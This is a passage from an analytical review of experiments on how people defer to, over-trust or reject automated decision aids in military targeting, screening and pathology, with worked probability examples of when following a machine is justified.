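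The text-box condition is the most relevant to military decision aids, because analysts usually see a label on a screen rather than work beside an android that responds to their choices. In this condition, the label alone led participants to reverse about two-thirds of the answers it contradicted.

People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their judgments more often. Online participants rated the robot's ability at this task 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own 2.9. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people followed the robot at least partly because they thought it competent, and not just to conform. This is plausible, but participants gave these ratings after the drone task, so someone who had just deferred to a robot four or five times might have rated it highly to make sense of their own behaviour.

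### The fall to "about 50%"

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the press release from Holbrook's university, reports that first choices were right about 70% of the time and that final choices fell to about 50%. But the paper's figures of 53.8% and 41.3% cover only the half of the trials on which the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, participants changed so few answers that accuracy can't have moved by more than about one point in the laboratory and two online. If it stayed at its initial level, the overall shares of right final answers were

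$$\frac{72.1 + 53.8}{2} \approx 63\% \quad \text{(laboratory)}, \qquad \frac{65.0 + 41.3}{2} \approx 53\% \quad \text{(online)}.$$

Across all trials, the advice reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online. The loss of roughly 20% reported for both experiments in the paper's discussion refers to the disagreement trials.

A participant who always copied the robot would have been right on 50% of trials, so an overall fall to 50% would mean that people's own memory of the pictures had contributed nothing to their final answers. Participants in the laboratory kept more than half of their initial advantage over guessing. Online participants kept only about a fifth, so the release's figure is nearly right for that sample if the 41.3% is correct.

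The release also states that "about two-thirds of people" let the robot change their minds, and The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* repeats the claim. The paper's figure is a share of decisions, not of people. A reversal rate of 67% could mean that everyone gave way on four of their six disagreement trials, or that two-thirds of participants always gave way and the rest never did. An armed force could respond to the second pattern by choosing its operators carefully, but selection would be much less useful if everyone gives way some of the time.

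### What the experiments can show about time pressure

The Engineer also reports that participants "had to make rapid decisions", but neither experiment had a response deadline. The final picture remained visible until the participant decided, and participants made the 12 decisions at their own pace. People deferred to the robot even though they had all the time they wanted, which suggests that removing a deadline is not enough to make people catch a machine's errors.

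Every picture appeared for only 650 ms. Because the exposure time never varied, the study cannot show that the short exposure caused the deference.

Two results suggest that short exposures might have contributed to participants' deference to the machine. Less confident participants reversed their decisions more often, and the online sample was both less accurate and more deferential than the laboratory sample. If shorter exposures make people less certain, they should also make people more willing to follow a machine. However, the experimenters did not manipulate confidence, and the two samples also differed in age, pay, setting and screen size.

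Longer exposures might not have helped much. If participants saw the pictures well enough but lost track of the eight symbols, showing fewer pictures would help more than showing each for longer. An experiment could settle this by randomly varying both exposure duration and the number of pictures, then comparing reversal rates.

The real problem most like this task is the earlier example of the pickup that crosses a gap between two walls before the feed drops, provided the analyst cannot replay the video.

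### Limits of the design

Holbrook and colleagues write that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures" and that they designed it to create a sense of grave stakes. Neither sample consisted of people with relevant expertise, and the researchers ask for studies with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. They also concede that the task was not especially stressful. Participants said they took it seriously, although the online sample excluded anyone who did not say so.

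The researchers also chose the difficulty deliberately, testing the pictures beforehand to find a level at which people would feel neither very sure nor completely lost. A reversal rate of 60 or 70% applies only to that level of difficulty. A random adviser would presumably change fewer minds on an easier task, where people began with an average confidence of 90.

The design also lacked a human adviser. The authors call it uncontroversial that uncertain people tend to change their answer when somebody disagrees with them. Without a condition in which a person gave the same random advice, the experiments can't show whether participants trusted the robot because it was a machine or would have deferred to any confident-sounding partner. The distinction matters for the remedy, because training people to distrust AI would do little to reduce a general readiness to accept second opinions.

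There was no neutral baseline, because the robot gave an opinion in every trial. Some people who are unsure of an answer will change it when asked again, regardless of anyone else's opinion. The 1 or 2% who changed their answer after the robot agreed are a poor guide to how many would do so without hearing the robot's opinion, because agreement discourages second thoughts. Kahn and colleagues later included scenarios with no recommendation, but participants could not revise their answers in them.

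Finally, participants had no way to learn how accurate the robot was. They trusted it more than its worthless advice warranted, but this does not show that they were irrational to follow it. A military analyst would usually have seen some of her software's mistakes, or would at least have test results to consult.

### Later studies

The online experiment repeated the laboratory result with a larger and more varied sample. Later work has mostly changed the task.

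Holbrook's own group moved to virtual reality. UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of the laboratory, traces his interest to research briefings funded by the US Air Force, where plans for drone swarms with a human operator "in the loop" frightened him. His team now simulates fires, with heat, smoke and the smell of burning, and attacks by gunmen. This supplies some of the stress that the drone task lacked. According to the profile, robots led people past clearly marked exits, and in one study more than half of the participants delayed their escape because a robot told them to stay.

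The profile also reports that people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, a clearer preference than in the drone experiments. However, it gives no sample sizes and no evidence of how many people would have obeyed a human in the same position.

*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) draws on its authors' research into grave decisions to propose that AI systems estimate how much a person over-trusts them and act to counter it. The paper's abstract reports no new experiment.

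*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often participants in a separate experiment abandoned a correct first answer for wrong AI advice. Those with previous experience of AI did so in 32.3% of cases, and those without it in 40.2%. Both rates are below the estimate of 53% for the laboratory drone task. The tasks are too different for the gap to mean much, but the lower rates are a reason not to assume that the "two-thirds" figure applies generally.

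The result hardest to reconcile with the drone experiments comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*), which tested soldiers using a close replica of a decision aid from real military targeting. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments showed strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that many people fear. Explaining the AI's output reduced the aversion.

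The two studies' results may differ partly because the participants had different tasks. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol, and a robot offered a second opinion about it. The Israeli participants judged strikes. According to a reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post, the Israeli experiments compared recommendations from AI with those from human analysts. If so, aversion in those experiments means trusting a machine less than a person, and someone who does so can still accept most of the machine's recommendations. The drone experiments had no human adviser, so they could not have detected that preference.

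In both studies, people were more cautious about a machine's advice when following it meant killing someone. The Israeli personnel were most averse to the AI when many bystanders might die, and Holbrook's participants were more willing to abandon an identification of "enemy" than one of "ally" when the AI disagreed.

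## When following the machine counts as over-trust

The drone-strike participants reversed about 60 to 70% of the answers that a robot contradicted. Their robot was guessing, so that rate was too high, but it would be too low for a robot that is almost never wrong. Diagnosing over-trust therefore requires knowing how often a person should give way, which depends on how accurate both the machine and the person are. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) likewise propose that people's use of an aid depends on the difference between its reliability and their own.

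### When a disagreement favours the machine

Suppose that an image has two possible labels, both equally likely. An analyst picks the right one with probability $p$ and her software with probability $q$. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an image that fools the software is no more likely than any other to fool her. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The software alone is right with probability $q(1-p)$, and the analyst alone with probability $p(1-q)$, so

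$$P(\text{machine right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p) + p(1-q)}.$$

This is more than one half only if $q$ is greater than $p$. For an analyst who is right 70% of the time, the results are:

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 images | Machine right when they disagree | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34 | 79% | The machine's |
| 70% | 42 | 50% | Either |
| 50% | 50 | 30% | The analyst's |

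Even the 90%-accurate machine is wrong about one time in five when it and the analyst disagree. Following it is still her best policy if she cannot check the image further.

The rule does not depend on the errors being independent. Let $b$ be the share of images that both get right. The machine alone is then right on a share $q-b$ of images and the analyst alone on $p-b$, so if $q$ exceeds $p$, the machine is right more often than the analyst when they disagree, whatever $b$ is. Shared errors do make agreement weaker evidence that both are right. With independent errors, the 70% analyst and the 90% machine are both wrong on 3% of images. If the same shadows mislead them both, that share could easily be 6%.

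Averages can also mislead, because $p$ differs from image to image. Say the analyst is right on 90% of clear images and 50% of blurred ones, half her images are blurred, and her software is right on 60% of each kind. Alone, she is right 70% of the time, but she would be right 75% of the time if she followed the software on the blurred images only. Software that is less accurate overall than its user can therefore still help, provided that the user knows which of her answers are guesses. If the software were also guessing on the blurred images, following it would not improve her accuracy.

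Finally, the decision to strike depends on how bad each kind of error would be, as well as on which label is more probable. If the analyst says "civilian" and the 90%-accurate machine says "enemy", the chance that the target is an enemy is 79%. A commander who considers killing a civilian four times as bad as sparing an enemy should strike only if that chance is above 80%, so she should hold fire even though the machine is probably right.

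Base rates matter more. If only one vehicle in ten is hostile, and the accuracies are the same for both kinds of vehicle, the chance that the machine is right when it labels a vehicle "enemy" and the analyst labels it "civilian" drops from 79% to 30%. When the labels are reversed, the machine is right 97% of the time. Under these conditions, she would over-trust the machine if she gave its two labels equal weight.

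### What the drone-strike participants had reason to believe

The online participants in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues rated the robot's ability at the task close to "good" (3.78 out of 5) and their own a little below "fair" (2.85). Someone who believes this thinks $q$ exceeds $p$ and should give way in most disagreements. Participants tended to keep the answers they felt surest of, which also fits the rule. Their increased confidence after the robot agreed makes sense given the same belief. Agreement with a machine that is right 90% of the time would raise a person's chance of being right from 70% to 95%, while agreement with a robot that guesses would leave it at 70%.

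Participants had little evidence for that belief. The robot had told them that it could process such imagery, and it had agreed with them in one practice trial. One agreement is weak evidence, because a machine that is right 90% of the time would agree with a person who is right 70% of the time in 66% of trials, and a machine that guesses would agree in 50%. But the task was to remember whether a picture had carried a tick or a tilde, and most people know that computers store pictures reliably, so it was reasonable to expect the robot to be good at this.

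People can also defer to a machine because of how it is described. Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* describes an experiment in which 41 people looked for blurred military targets with an aid presented as either an "expert" or a "novice". They followed the "expert" more often and were more likely to confirm targets it had falsely identified.

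Twelve trials were too few to show participants that the robot was unreliable, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have noticed something wrong with a robot that contradicted them half the time. A robot that is right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who is right 70% of the time in 34% of trials, or about four in twelve. It would disagree in six or more of the twelve about 19% of the time by chance. Every participant saw exactly six disagreements, which is only about twice as likely with a robot that guesses as with one that is right 90% of the time. Someone who started out 90% sure that the robot was accurate rather than guessing should still have been about 82% sure at the end.

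That calculation also assumes that participants knew they were right 70% of the time. A participant who thinks they are right only 55% of the time should expect a machine that is right 90% of the time to disagree with them in 46% of trials, which is hard to tell from 50%. Someone guessing at random will disagree with the machine 50% of the time however good it is, so they can't learn anything about the machine from the disagreement rate.

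An analyst could learn more from disagreements over a longer period. If a machine were right 90% of the time and a person 70%, the chance of their disagreeing on 50 or more of 100 trials would be less than one in a thousand. An analyst who knew her own accuracy could therefore detect a guessing machine within a few days' work, even if nobody told her which answers were right.

The drone-strike participants over-trusted the robot because they applied a sensible rule to a mistaken estimate of its accuracy. An armed force that wants to prevent this should give its analysts their software's test results, because telling them to think harder wouldn't correct the estimate.

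It is less clear how well those participants chose which answers to reverse, because the online figures conflict. The published regression implies that they reversed roughly 62% of their correct answers and 77% of their wrong ones. That would have left them right on about 52% of disagreement trials, but the published figure is 41.3%. The researchers archived their data publicly, so counting the reversals directly would settle the question.

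### Random errors and patterned errors

Random advice is useful to an experimenter because it carries no information. If people's final answers are better than chance, the skill must be their own, and if they follow the advice, its quality can't be the reason. With an accurate machine, the experimenter would find it harder to distinguish people who had sensibly judged it reliable from people who had stopped checking.

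An adviser that gives twelve random labels also can't build up a good record. Onnasch and Wickens (2013) note in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* that operators sometimes over-rely on automation because it worked properly for a long time before its first failure. The drone-strike results may therefore understate how readily an experienced analyst would accept a rare error.

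Real software also tends to make mistakes on particular kinds of image. Suppose a program correctly labels 98% of ordinary vehicles but only 18% of hay trailers, most of which it mistakes for rocket launchers. If a tenth of the traffic is trailers, its overall accuracy is 90%. An analyst who is right 70% of the time on everything would raise her accuracy to 90% by always following it. If she learned to rely on her own judgment for trailers, she would reach 95%. But at harvest time, when half the traffic is trailers, the program's accuracy falls to 58%, and always following it would make her less accurate than she was alone. She could not foresee this from a single accuracy figure measured in another season.

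In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested how people respond to an AI that is consistently wrong about one type of case. They showed 169 psychology students square images of 2,500 dark and light cells, presented as human tissue. The students had to say whether each sample showed a fictitious disease, and the answer depended only on which colour was in the majority. About half also saw a label from a fictitious AI above each image. The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark and 60% light cells. The researchers left samples with that ratio out of the first ten trials so that the students would begin with some trust in the AI.

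Students without the AI misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten critical samples, and students with it misclassified 2.21. The more accurate students thought the AI was, the more of these errors they made. This is a clearer case of over-trust than the drone task because unaided students were right about 93% of the time on these samples, which were one of the harder types, while the AI was right 83% of the time across all samples. Students could also check the AI's label against the evidence shown next to it on the screen.

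Even so, the assisted students rejected the wrong label nearly four times out of five. By the earlier estimate, participants in the laboratory drone study kept fewer than half of their correct answers when the robot contradicted them. One plausible reason for the difference is that the students could still see the answer, whereas the drone participants had to remember it. The students also varied widely, and some seem to have followed most of the wrong labels while many followed none.

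### How people respond to a known accuracy

People who are told how accurate a machine is may not use that information. Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, and her colleagues tested this in a series of studies on finding camouflaged soldiers. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, and about half contained one soldier. Each slide was visible for about three-quarters of a second, slightly longer than the pictures in the drone task. In both tasks, participants could then take as long as they liked to answer.

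In one set of studies, which Dzindolet and colleagues summarise in the Army report, the students saw a computer's answer before giving their own. This "contrast detector" displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. It was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the students learned its reliability early on. The experimenters told them that missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there were equally serious mistakes.

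The researchers defined *misuse* as the chance that a student erred when the aid was wrong, and *disuse* as the chance that a student erred when the aid was right. Misuse was 0.27 and disuse 0.13. Misuse was higher at all three levels of reliability, and the researchers concluded that the students were biased towards the aid.

The gap shows that the aid influenced the students, but it doesn't show that the influence was excessive. A student who ignored the aid completely and was wrong on 20% of slides would score 0.20 on both measures. Whether 0.27 and 0.13 amount to over-trust depends on how often the aid was wrong. If the same two rates applied in every group, the overall error rates would be:

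| Aid's accuracy | Errors if students had copied the aid | Errors implied by 0.27 and 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 14% |
| 75% | 25% | 17% |
| 60% | 40% | 19% |

Students with the 90% aid would have done better to copy it every time, so "misuse" is a misleading name for their main problem. (These figures are approximate. The researchers did not simply count mistakes, but derived the error rates from a signal detection measure of how well students told slides with a soldier from slides without one.)

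The better evidence of poor judgement is that the students apparently gave similar weight to an aid that was 60% reliable and one that was 90% reliable, although the first deserved much less. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that reliability might have mattered more if students had received feedback after every slide.

In another set of studies, from 1999, the students saw the aid's verdict only after they had answered and rated their confidence. Afterward, some of them learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The experimenters offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides, and let each student choose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's. Of the students who knew that the aid had done far better, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, 67% ignored an aid that had made half as many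 errors as they had.

Turning down a more accurate aid is algorithm aversion, though it cost these students little. A student who was right on 80% of slides and turned down an aid that was right on 90% would lose an average of 50 cents. Nearly a quarter of the students explained that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast to timing, arguing that advice can replace a person's own effort when it comes first but not after the person has answered. But participants in the two sets of studies also faced different questions, and accepting help with one doubtful slide is a smaller step than handing over all ten. The drone-strike participants also deferred to the robot even though they had given their own answer before hearing from it.

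Whether people see the machine fail may better explain the difference. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students at first considered an automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters explained why the aid might err. That explanation increased their reliance on the aid, even when this was unwarranted. Participants in the drone-strike study never learned the right answers, so they never saw the robot fail. Analysts who see good software make an obvious mistake might likewise stop using it, and a plausible explanation for such a mistake might lead them to rely on bad software again.

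However, visible failures do not always change behaviour. The Army report also describes experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically. One subsystem failed occasionally, but people rarely switched modes after a failure. Some consistently preferred manual control, while others preferred automation.

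Agarwal and Moehring (2025) asked people to check facts online with the help of AI predictions. People gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. In the formula, they overestimated $p$ more than they underestimated $q$. Telling such people how accurate the machine is would fix only the smaller part of the problem, because they also need to know how accurate they are.

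In the same experiment, people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The formula treats the person's accuracy as fixed, but a confident machine may lower it. An analyst who is right 70% of the time alone could be right much less often when a label is already on the screen, in which case her approval adds less than her test scores suggest. Similarly, in an earlier study cited in the Army report, pilots who received a poor flight plan from a computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

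Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing whether people resist bad advice better if they must think first, or if they see the advice only when they ask for it. Kokje has since tested versions of this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, where people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. Some saw the AI's advice only on request, and others only when it contradicted their answer. Over-reliance fell, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. Whether these restrictions are worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI is right, and with a very accurate system they could increase the total number of errors.

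### How accurate an aid must be to help

Reviews of past experiments have proposed that aids improve performance if they are right more than about 70% of the time and otherwise make it worse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...* puts the threshold at about 75%, which corresponds to a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.35, a level at which an aid is still quite informative.

In principle, no such threshold should exist, because a person who knows that an aid is bad can ignore it and perform about as well as before, with only some attention lost to it. Performance drops when an aid's reliability is below the threshold because people keep depending on it when they would do better without it. Above the threshold, people rely too little on aids that are more accurate than they are, so they do better than they would alone but worse than if they always followed the aid. Dzindolet's students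 apparently showed this pattern with the 90% aid. A 70% threshold therefore describes how people typically behave, and training or a different display could move it.

Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, examined whether the 70% figure holds when soldiers search for vehicles and found no single threshold. The accuracy an aid needed depended on whether it tended to miss vehicles or raise false alarms, how far away the vehicles were, and whether people had to detect a vehicle or identify its type. It also varied with the measure of performance. The formula predicts roughly this, since distance and difficulty change how accurate people are without the aid. These factors had less effect on how much people said they trusted the aid, so people may not have noticed when it was making their performance worse.

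After many false alarms, people start to ignore an aid's alerts, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. After many misses, they stop relying on the aid to find every target and search the image themselves. Two aids with the same overall accuracy can therefore lead to different mistakes. If an aid often labels farm vehicles "enemy", analysts may learn to doubt that label, which protects civilians but also lets real enemies through. If an aid almost never misses a target, analysts have little reason to look outside the boxes it draws.

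Designers can trade misses against false alarms by adjusting an automatic target recogniser's threshold, as Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) explain in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. The best threshold for the machine alone may be wrong for the machine and its user together. The Army report cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods that found this for a monitoring task. A supplier's accuracy tests therefore do not show how well analysts will perform with the product.

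The two kinds of error are especially unequal in systems that identify friendly troops. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) describes devices that let a gunner send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target. A returned signal identifies the target as a friend. If no signal returns, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment. A gunner who takes a missing signal to mean "enemy" is trusting the device to identify enemies, which it was not built to do.

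*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested a rifle-mounted identification system at 100% and 60% reliability. Reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets people fired on, and the size of the effect depended on how well they could see. Reliability had no significant effect on how many threats they missed. The study appears, from its published statistics, to have had only twelve participants, which is too few to rule out an effect on missed threats.

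### Errors that remain after the machine is gone

A biased aid can also change how people judge images after they stop using it. In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute had 199 people classify 60 tissue samples. About half the people used the biased AI, and the rest worked alone. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without help. Those who had used the AI kept making its characteristic error.

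The researchers call this *inherited bias*. It differs from deference because no machine was present. The participants had apparently taken their idea of a diseased sample from the labels, even though the correct rule was simple and they had practised it beforehand. Military categories are much vaguer than a rule about whether most cells are dark. An analyst who has spent a year with software that labels men on motorcycles as fighters may come to see them as fighters herself, and she will rarely be corrected.

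An analyst who has inherited the machine's bias is a weaker check on it, and accuracy figures can hide this. Her overall accuracy might barely fall, but her new errors would be on the same images that the machine gets wrong, so she would disagree with it less often when it is wrong. Testing analysts without the software for a day would not reveal the problem either, unless someone compared them with analysts who had never used it.

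Vicente and Matute tested a simple remedy in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. They gave participants the same figure for the AI's reliability, described either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Stressing the risk of error did more to reduce the bias that participants acquired from the AI. If wording alone can change how much people rely on a machine, knowing its error rate is not enough to make their trust accurate. A warning that makes analysts more suspicious of every label could also lead them to reject correct ones, as delayed advice did in Kokje's experiment. A warning about a specific weakness, such as hay trailers, would be safer, but someone has to discover the weakness first.

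## Whether a deadline makes people follow the machine more

A warning about hay trailers would help an analyst only if she had time to look for one. Critics of machine-assisted targeting often assume that a deadline makes people defer to the machine. The argument has three steps:

1. With less time, people check the machine's advice less.
2. When they check it less, they follow it more.
3. When they follow it more, they accept more of its errors.

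There is good experimental evidence that people check the machine less under a deadline, mixed evidence that they defer to it more, and rather weak evidence that they accept more of its errors.

A deadline also makes people worse at the task when they have no machine. Someone who makes more mistakes will disagree with an accurate machine more often, and so will have more chances to change an answer. A hurried person can therefore change more answers without being any more likely to defer to the machine when they disagree.

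### Less time and less checking

People who search a picture under time pressure answer faster and make more mistakes. *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior* reviews studies that set time limits or told people to hurry, and finds this trade-off throughout, in tasks from screening X-rays to finding letters.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, directly measured how much people checked, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Forty-five novices looked for a gun or a knife in X-ray images of luggage, with a countdown of 5 seconds for some and 10 seconds for the others. Each bag appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants dragged a small window across it to uncover one part at a time, and the software recorded how much they uncovered. On half of the trials,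 a decision aid had already shown a red circle for a threat or a green one for no threat.

People given 5 seconds were worse at detecting threats. When a bag was harmless, they also uncovered less of it before answering. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers excluded three people from the 5-second group who had stopped answering or stopped uncovering the pictures.

Checking the aid less often can be sensible. In each block of 60 bags, half of which held a threat, the aid missed one threat and raised eight false alarms. Its green circle was therefore right 22 times out of 23, and its red circle only 29 times out of 37. A hurried screener who checked only the bags with red circles would have missed just one threat per block by accepting the green ones.

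In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched for letters in a simulated medical image, again by uncovering it with a mouse. They searched less when hurried, and also when they had a highly reliable aid. Time pressure lowered the sensitivity of people who worked alone, but not of those with the aid. People with the aid probably relied on it to make up for some of the search they had skipped.

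### When hurry raises dependence

The clearest evidence that time pressure makes people defer more to a machine comes from a task close to military identification. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People under time pressure depended on the aid more than people with more time to evaluate its recommendations. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not.

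Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, summarise a related experiment by Rice and Keller. With enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with the aid and did as well as it would have done alone, or better.

The same behaviour can help with one aid and harm with another, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose an unhurried operator follows the aid without checking on 40% of images and judges the rest herself with 80% accuracy. A deadline raises the unchecked share to 80% and lowers her own accuracy to 65%. If $f$ is the share she follows unchecked, $p$ her own accuracy and $q$ the aid's, she is right on a share $fq + (1-f)p$ of all images. If her errors are independent of the aid's, she catches a share $(1-f)p$ of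 its mistakes.

| Aid's accuracy | Right answers, unhurried | Right answers, hurried | Aid's errors caught, unhurried | Aid's errors caught, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 89% | 48% | 13% |
| 60% | 72% | 61% | 48% | 13% |

With these numbers, time pressure improves the operator's overall accuracy whenever the aid is right more than 87.5% of the time, so she makes more correct decisions with the 95% aid under a deadline. But she then catches only about one in eight of the aid's errors, down from nearly half without the deadline. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might cure people's under-dependence on very reliable systems. They could be right about total accuracy, but time pressure is a poor remedy if the operator's job is to stop the aid's rare mistakes.

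Tunstall and Rice then varied both the time available and how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped more when the targets were hard to find than when they were easy. That makes sense, because a person who can spot the target at a glance gains little by deferring to the aid.

Dependence can also mean asking a machine for help. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) had people act as strike planners, matching missiles to missions. They called on the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their strategies for solving the problem did not shift significantly. This is only weak evidence of deference, because someone can ask for more suggestions and still examine each one as before. The pressure also came from a change in time requirements towards the end of the mission, when people had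 had more practice and may have been more tired.

### Luggage screening and the order of advice

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no benefit from time pressure. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray of luggage. Some worked without an aid, some had a highly reliable aid, and some had an aid of low reliability. The aid gave its advice before the inspection in one experiment and afterwards in the other, where participants then made their final decision.

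Time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid when the advice came first, but harmed only the people who worked alone when the advice came afterwards. Neither experiment showed any overall improvement under time pressure, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

Later papers cite these experiments in support of opposite conclusions. Rosbach and colleagues list them as evidence that people rely less on a machine when time is critical. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, take them as a sign that time pressure may increase over-reliance, and point out that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Both readings are possible because the main results concern performance, which can fall because people follow the aid too much, follow it too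 little, or see less of the bag.

#### Why the pair does worse than the aid

A person improves on an aid only by rejecting its wrong advice more than they spoil its right advice. Let $c$ be the share of the aid's wrong answers that the person ends up correcting, and $o$ the share of its right answers that the person ends up overruling. The pair is right on a share

$$q(1-o) + (1-q)c$$

of cases. This is better than the aid's own accuracy $q$ only if

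$$\frac{c}{o} > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

To improve on the accuracy of an aid that is right 60% of the time, a person must be more than 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the aid is right 92.3% of the time, the person must be more than 12 times as likely. Few people are that selective, so the more accurate the aid, the harder it is for a person to improve on it.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 Americans judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and answered again. The researchers told them truthfully how accurate the system was. The advice helped, raising accuracy from 65.3% on first answers to 78.9% on final answers, but participants would have scored 92.3% if they had always copied the system.

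Based on estimates from the published counts, the system made about 8 errors in every 100 trials, and participants corrected about 2 of them. They also gave wrong final answers in about 15 trials where the system was right. They were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one. To match the system's accuracy, they needed to be about 12 times as likely.

A military force might accept lower accuracy if the two corrected errors would have killed civilians and the fifteen new ones only let enemy vehicles pass. But people who overrule good advice this often make both kinds of mistake, unless something makes them distrust "enemy" labels in particular.

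#### What the order changes

The order may matter because advice that comes first can replace a person's own effort, as Dzindolet and colleagues argued. A screener who has seen a green circle may stop searching early, and a short deadline gives her another reason to stop. If she must inspect the bag and answer before seeing the advice, her first judgement doesn't depend on the aid, and the advice can then help her correct some of the errors she made in haste. This explanation fits the luggage results, but Rieger and Manzey tested the two orders in separate experiments, so differences between the groups could have contributed.

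*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) similarly predicts that a deadline will increase over-reliance when the AI's advice comes first, but not necessarily when it comes after the person's own answer. Earlier work had found that giving advice afterwards reduces over-reliance, but it also slows people down. This is a problem for an analyst with ten seconds, who has to make two decisions in that time.

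An analyst who answers before seeing the machine's answer makes her first judgement without its influence, but it can still change her final judgement, as the reversals in the drone-strike experiments showed. Recording her first answer at least preserves evidence of what she thought beforehand.

### How often errors get through, and how serious they are

The face-matching experiment directly tested whether hurried people accept more wrong advice, although it limited only how long they saw the faces and let them take as long as they liked to answer. Each pair of faces was visible for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and disappeared before the advice arrived. Participants changed 14.8% of their answers after a 10-second view and 17.7% after a 2-second view, which Hua and colleagues describe as increased reliance on the system.

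Much of the increase came from people disagreeing with the system more often. Their first answers were right about 68% of the time after a 10-second view and 63% after a 2-second view, so the shorter view led to more mistakes that the system could contradict. By a rough estimate from the published averages, the share of disagreements in which people reversed their answer rose only from about 47% to about 49%.

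When the system was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy at every exposure duration, and the drop was not significantly larger after a shorter view. Participants lost 31% of their correct first answers after a 10-second view and 44% after a 2-second view, but the second figure is based on fewer correct first answers, and each condition contained only two system errors. Hua and colleagues warn that a study with more errors might find an effect.

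People were less accurate on these trials when they had less time, even before they saw the machine's advice. A machine's mistake can therefore go uncorrected because a hurried person independently makes the same one, in which case telling that person to be more sceptical of the machine would not help.

#### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 trained pathology staff, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with predictions from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of them. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

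The AI improved the estimates overall. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, above which a sample is suitable for a certain genetic test. They counted automation bias when someone's first estimate was on the correct side of this threshold and the person then followed the AI to the wrong side.

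This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each time. The deadline did not change how often automation bias occurred. (The 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so it can't be compared with the reversal rates of 60 to 70% in the drone-strike study.)

In the cases of automation bias, errors in the estimates did seem more serious with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. A worse estimate might lead to a worse treatment. However, errors varied so widely within each group of 19 that the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance. Its standard error is about 6 points if the cases are treated as independent.

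The evidence that the pathologists moved closer to the AI's advice is stronger. The researchers calculated

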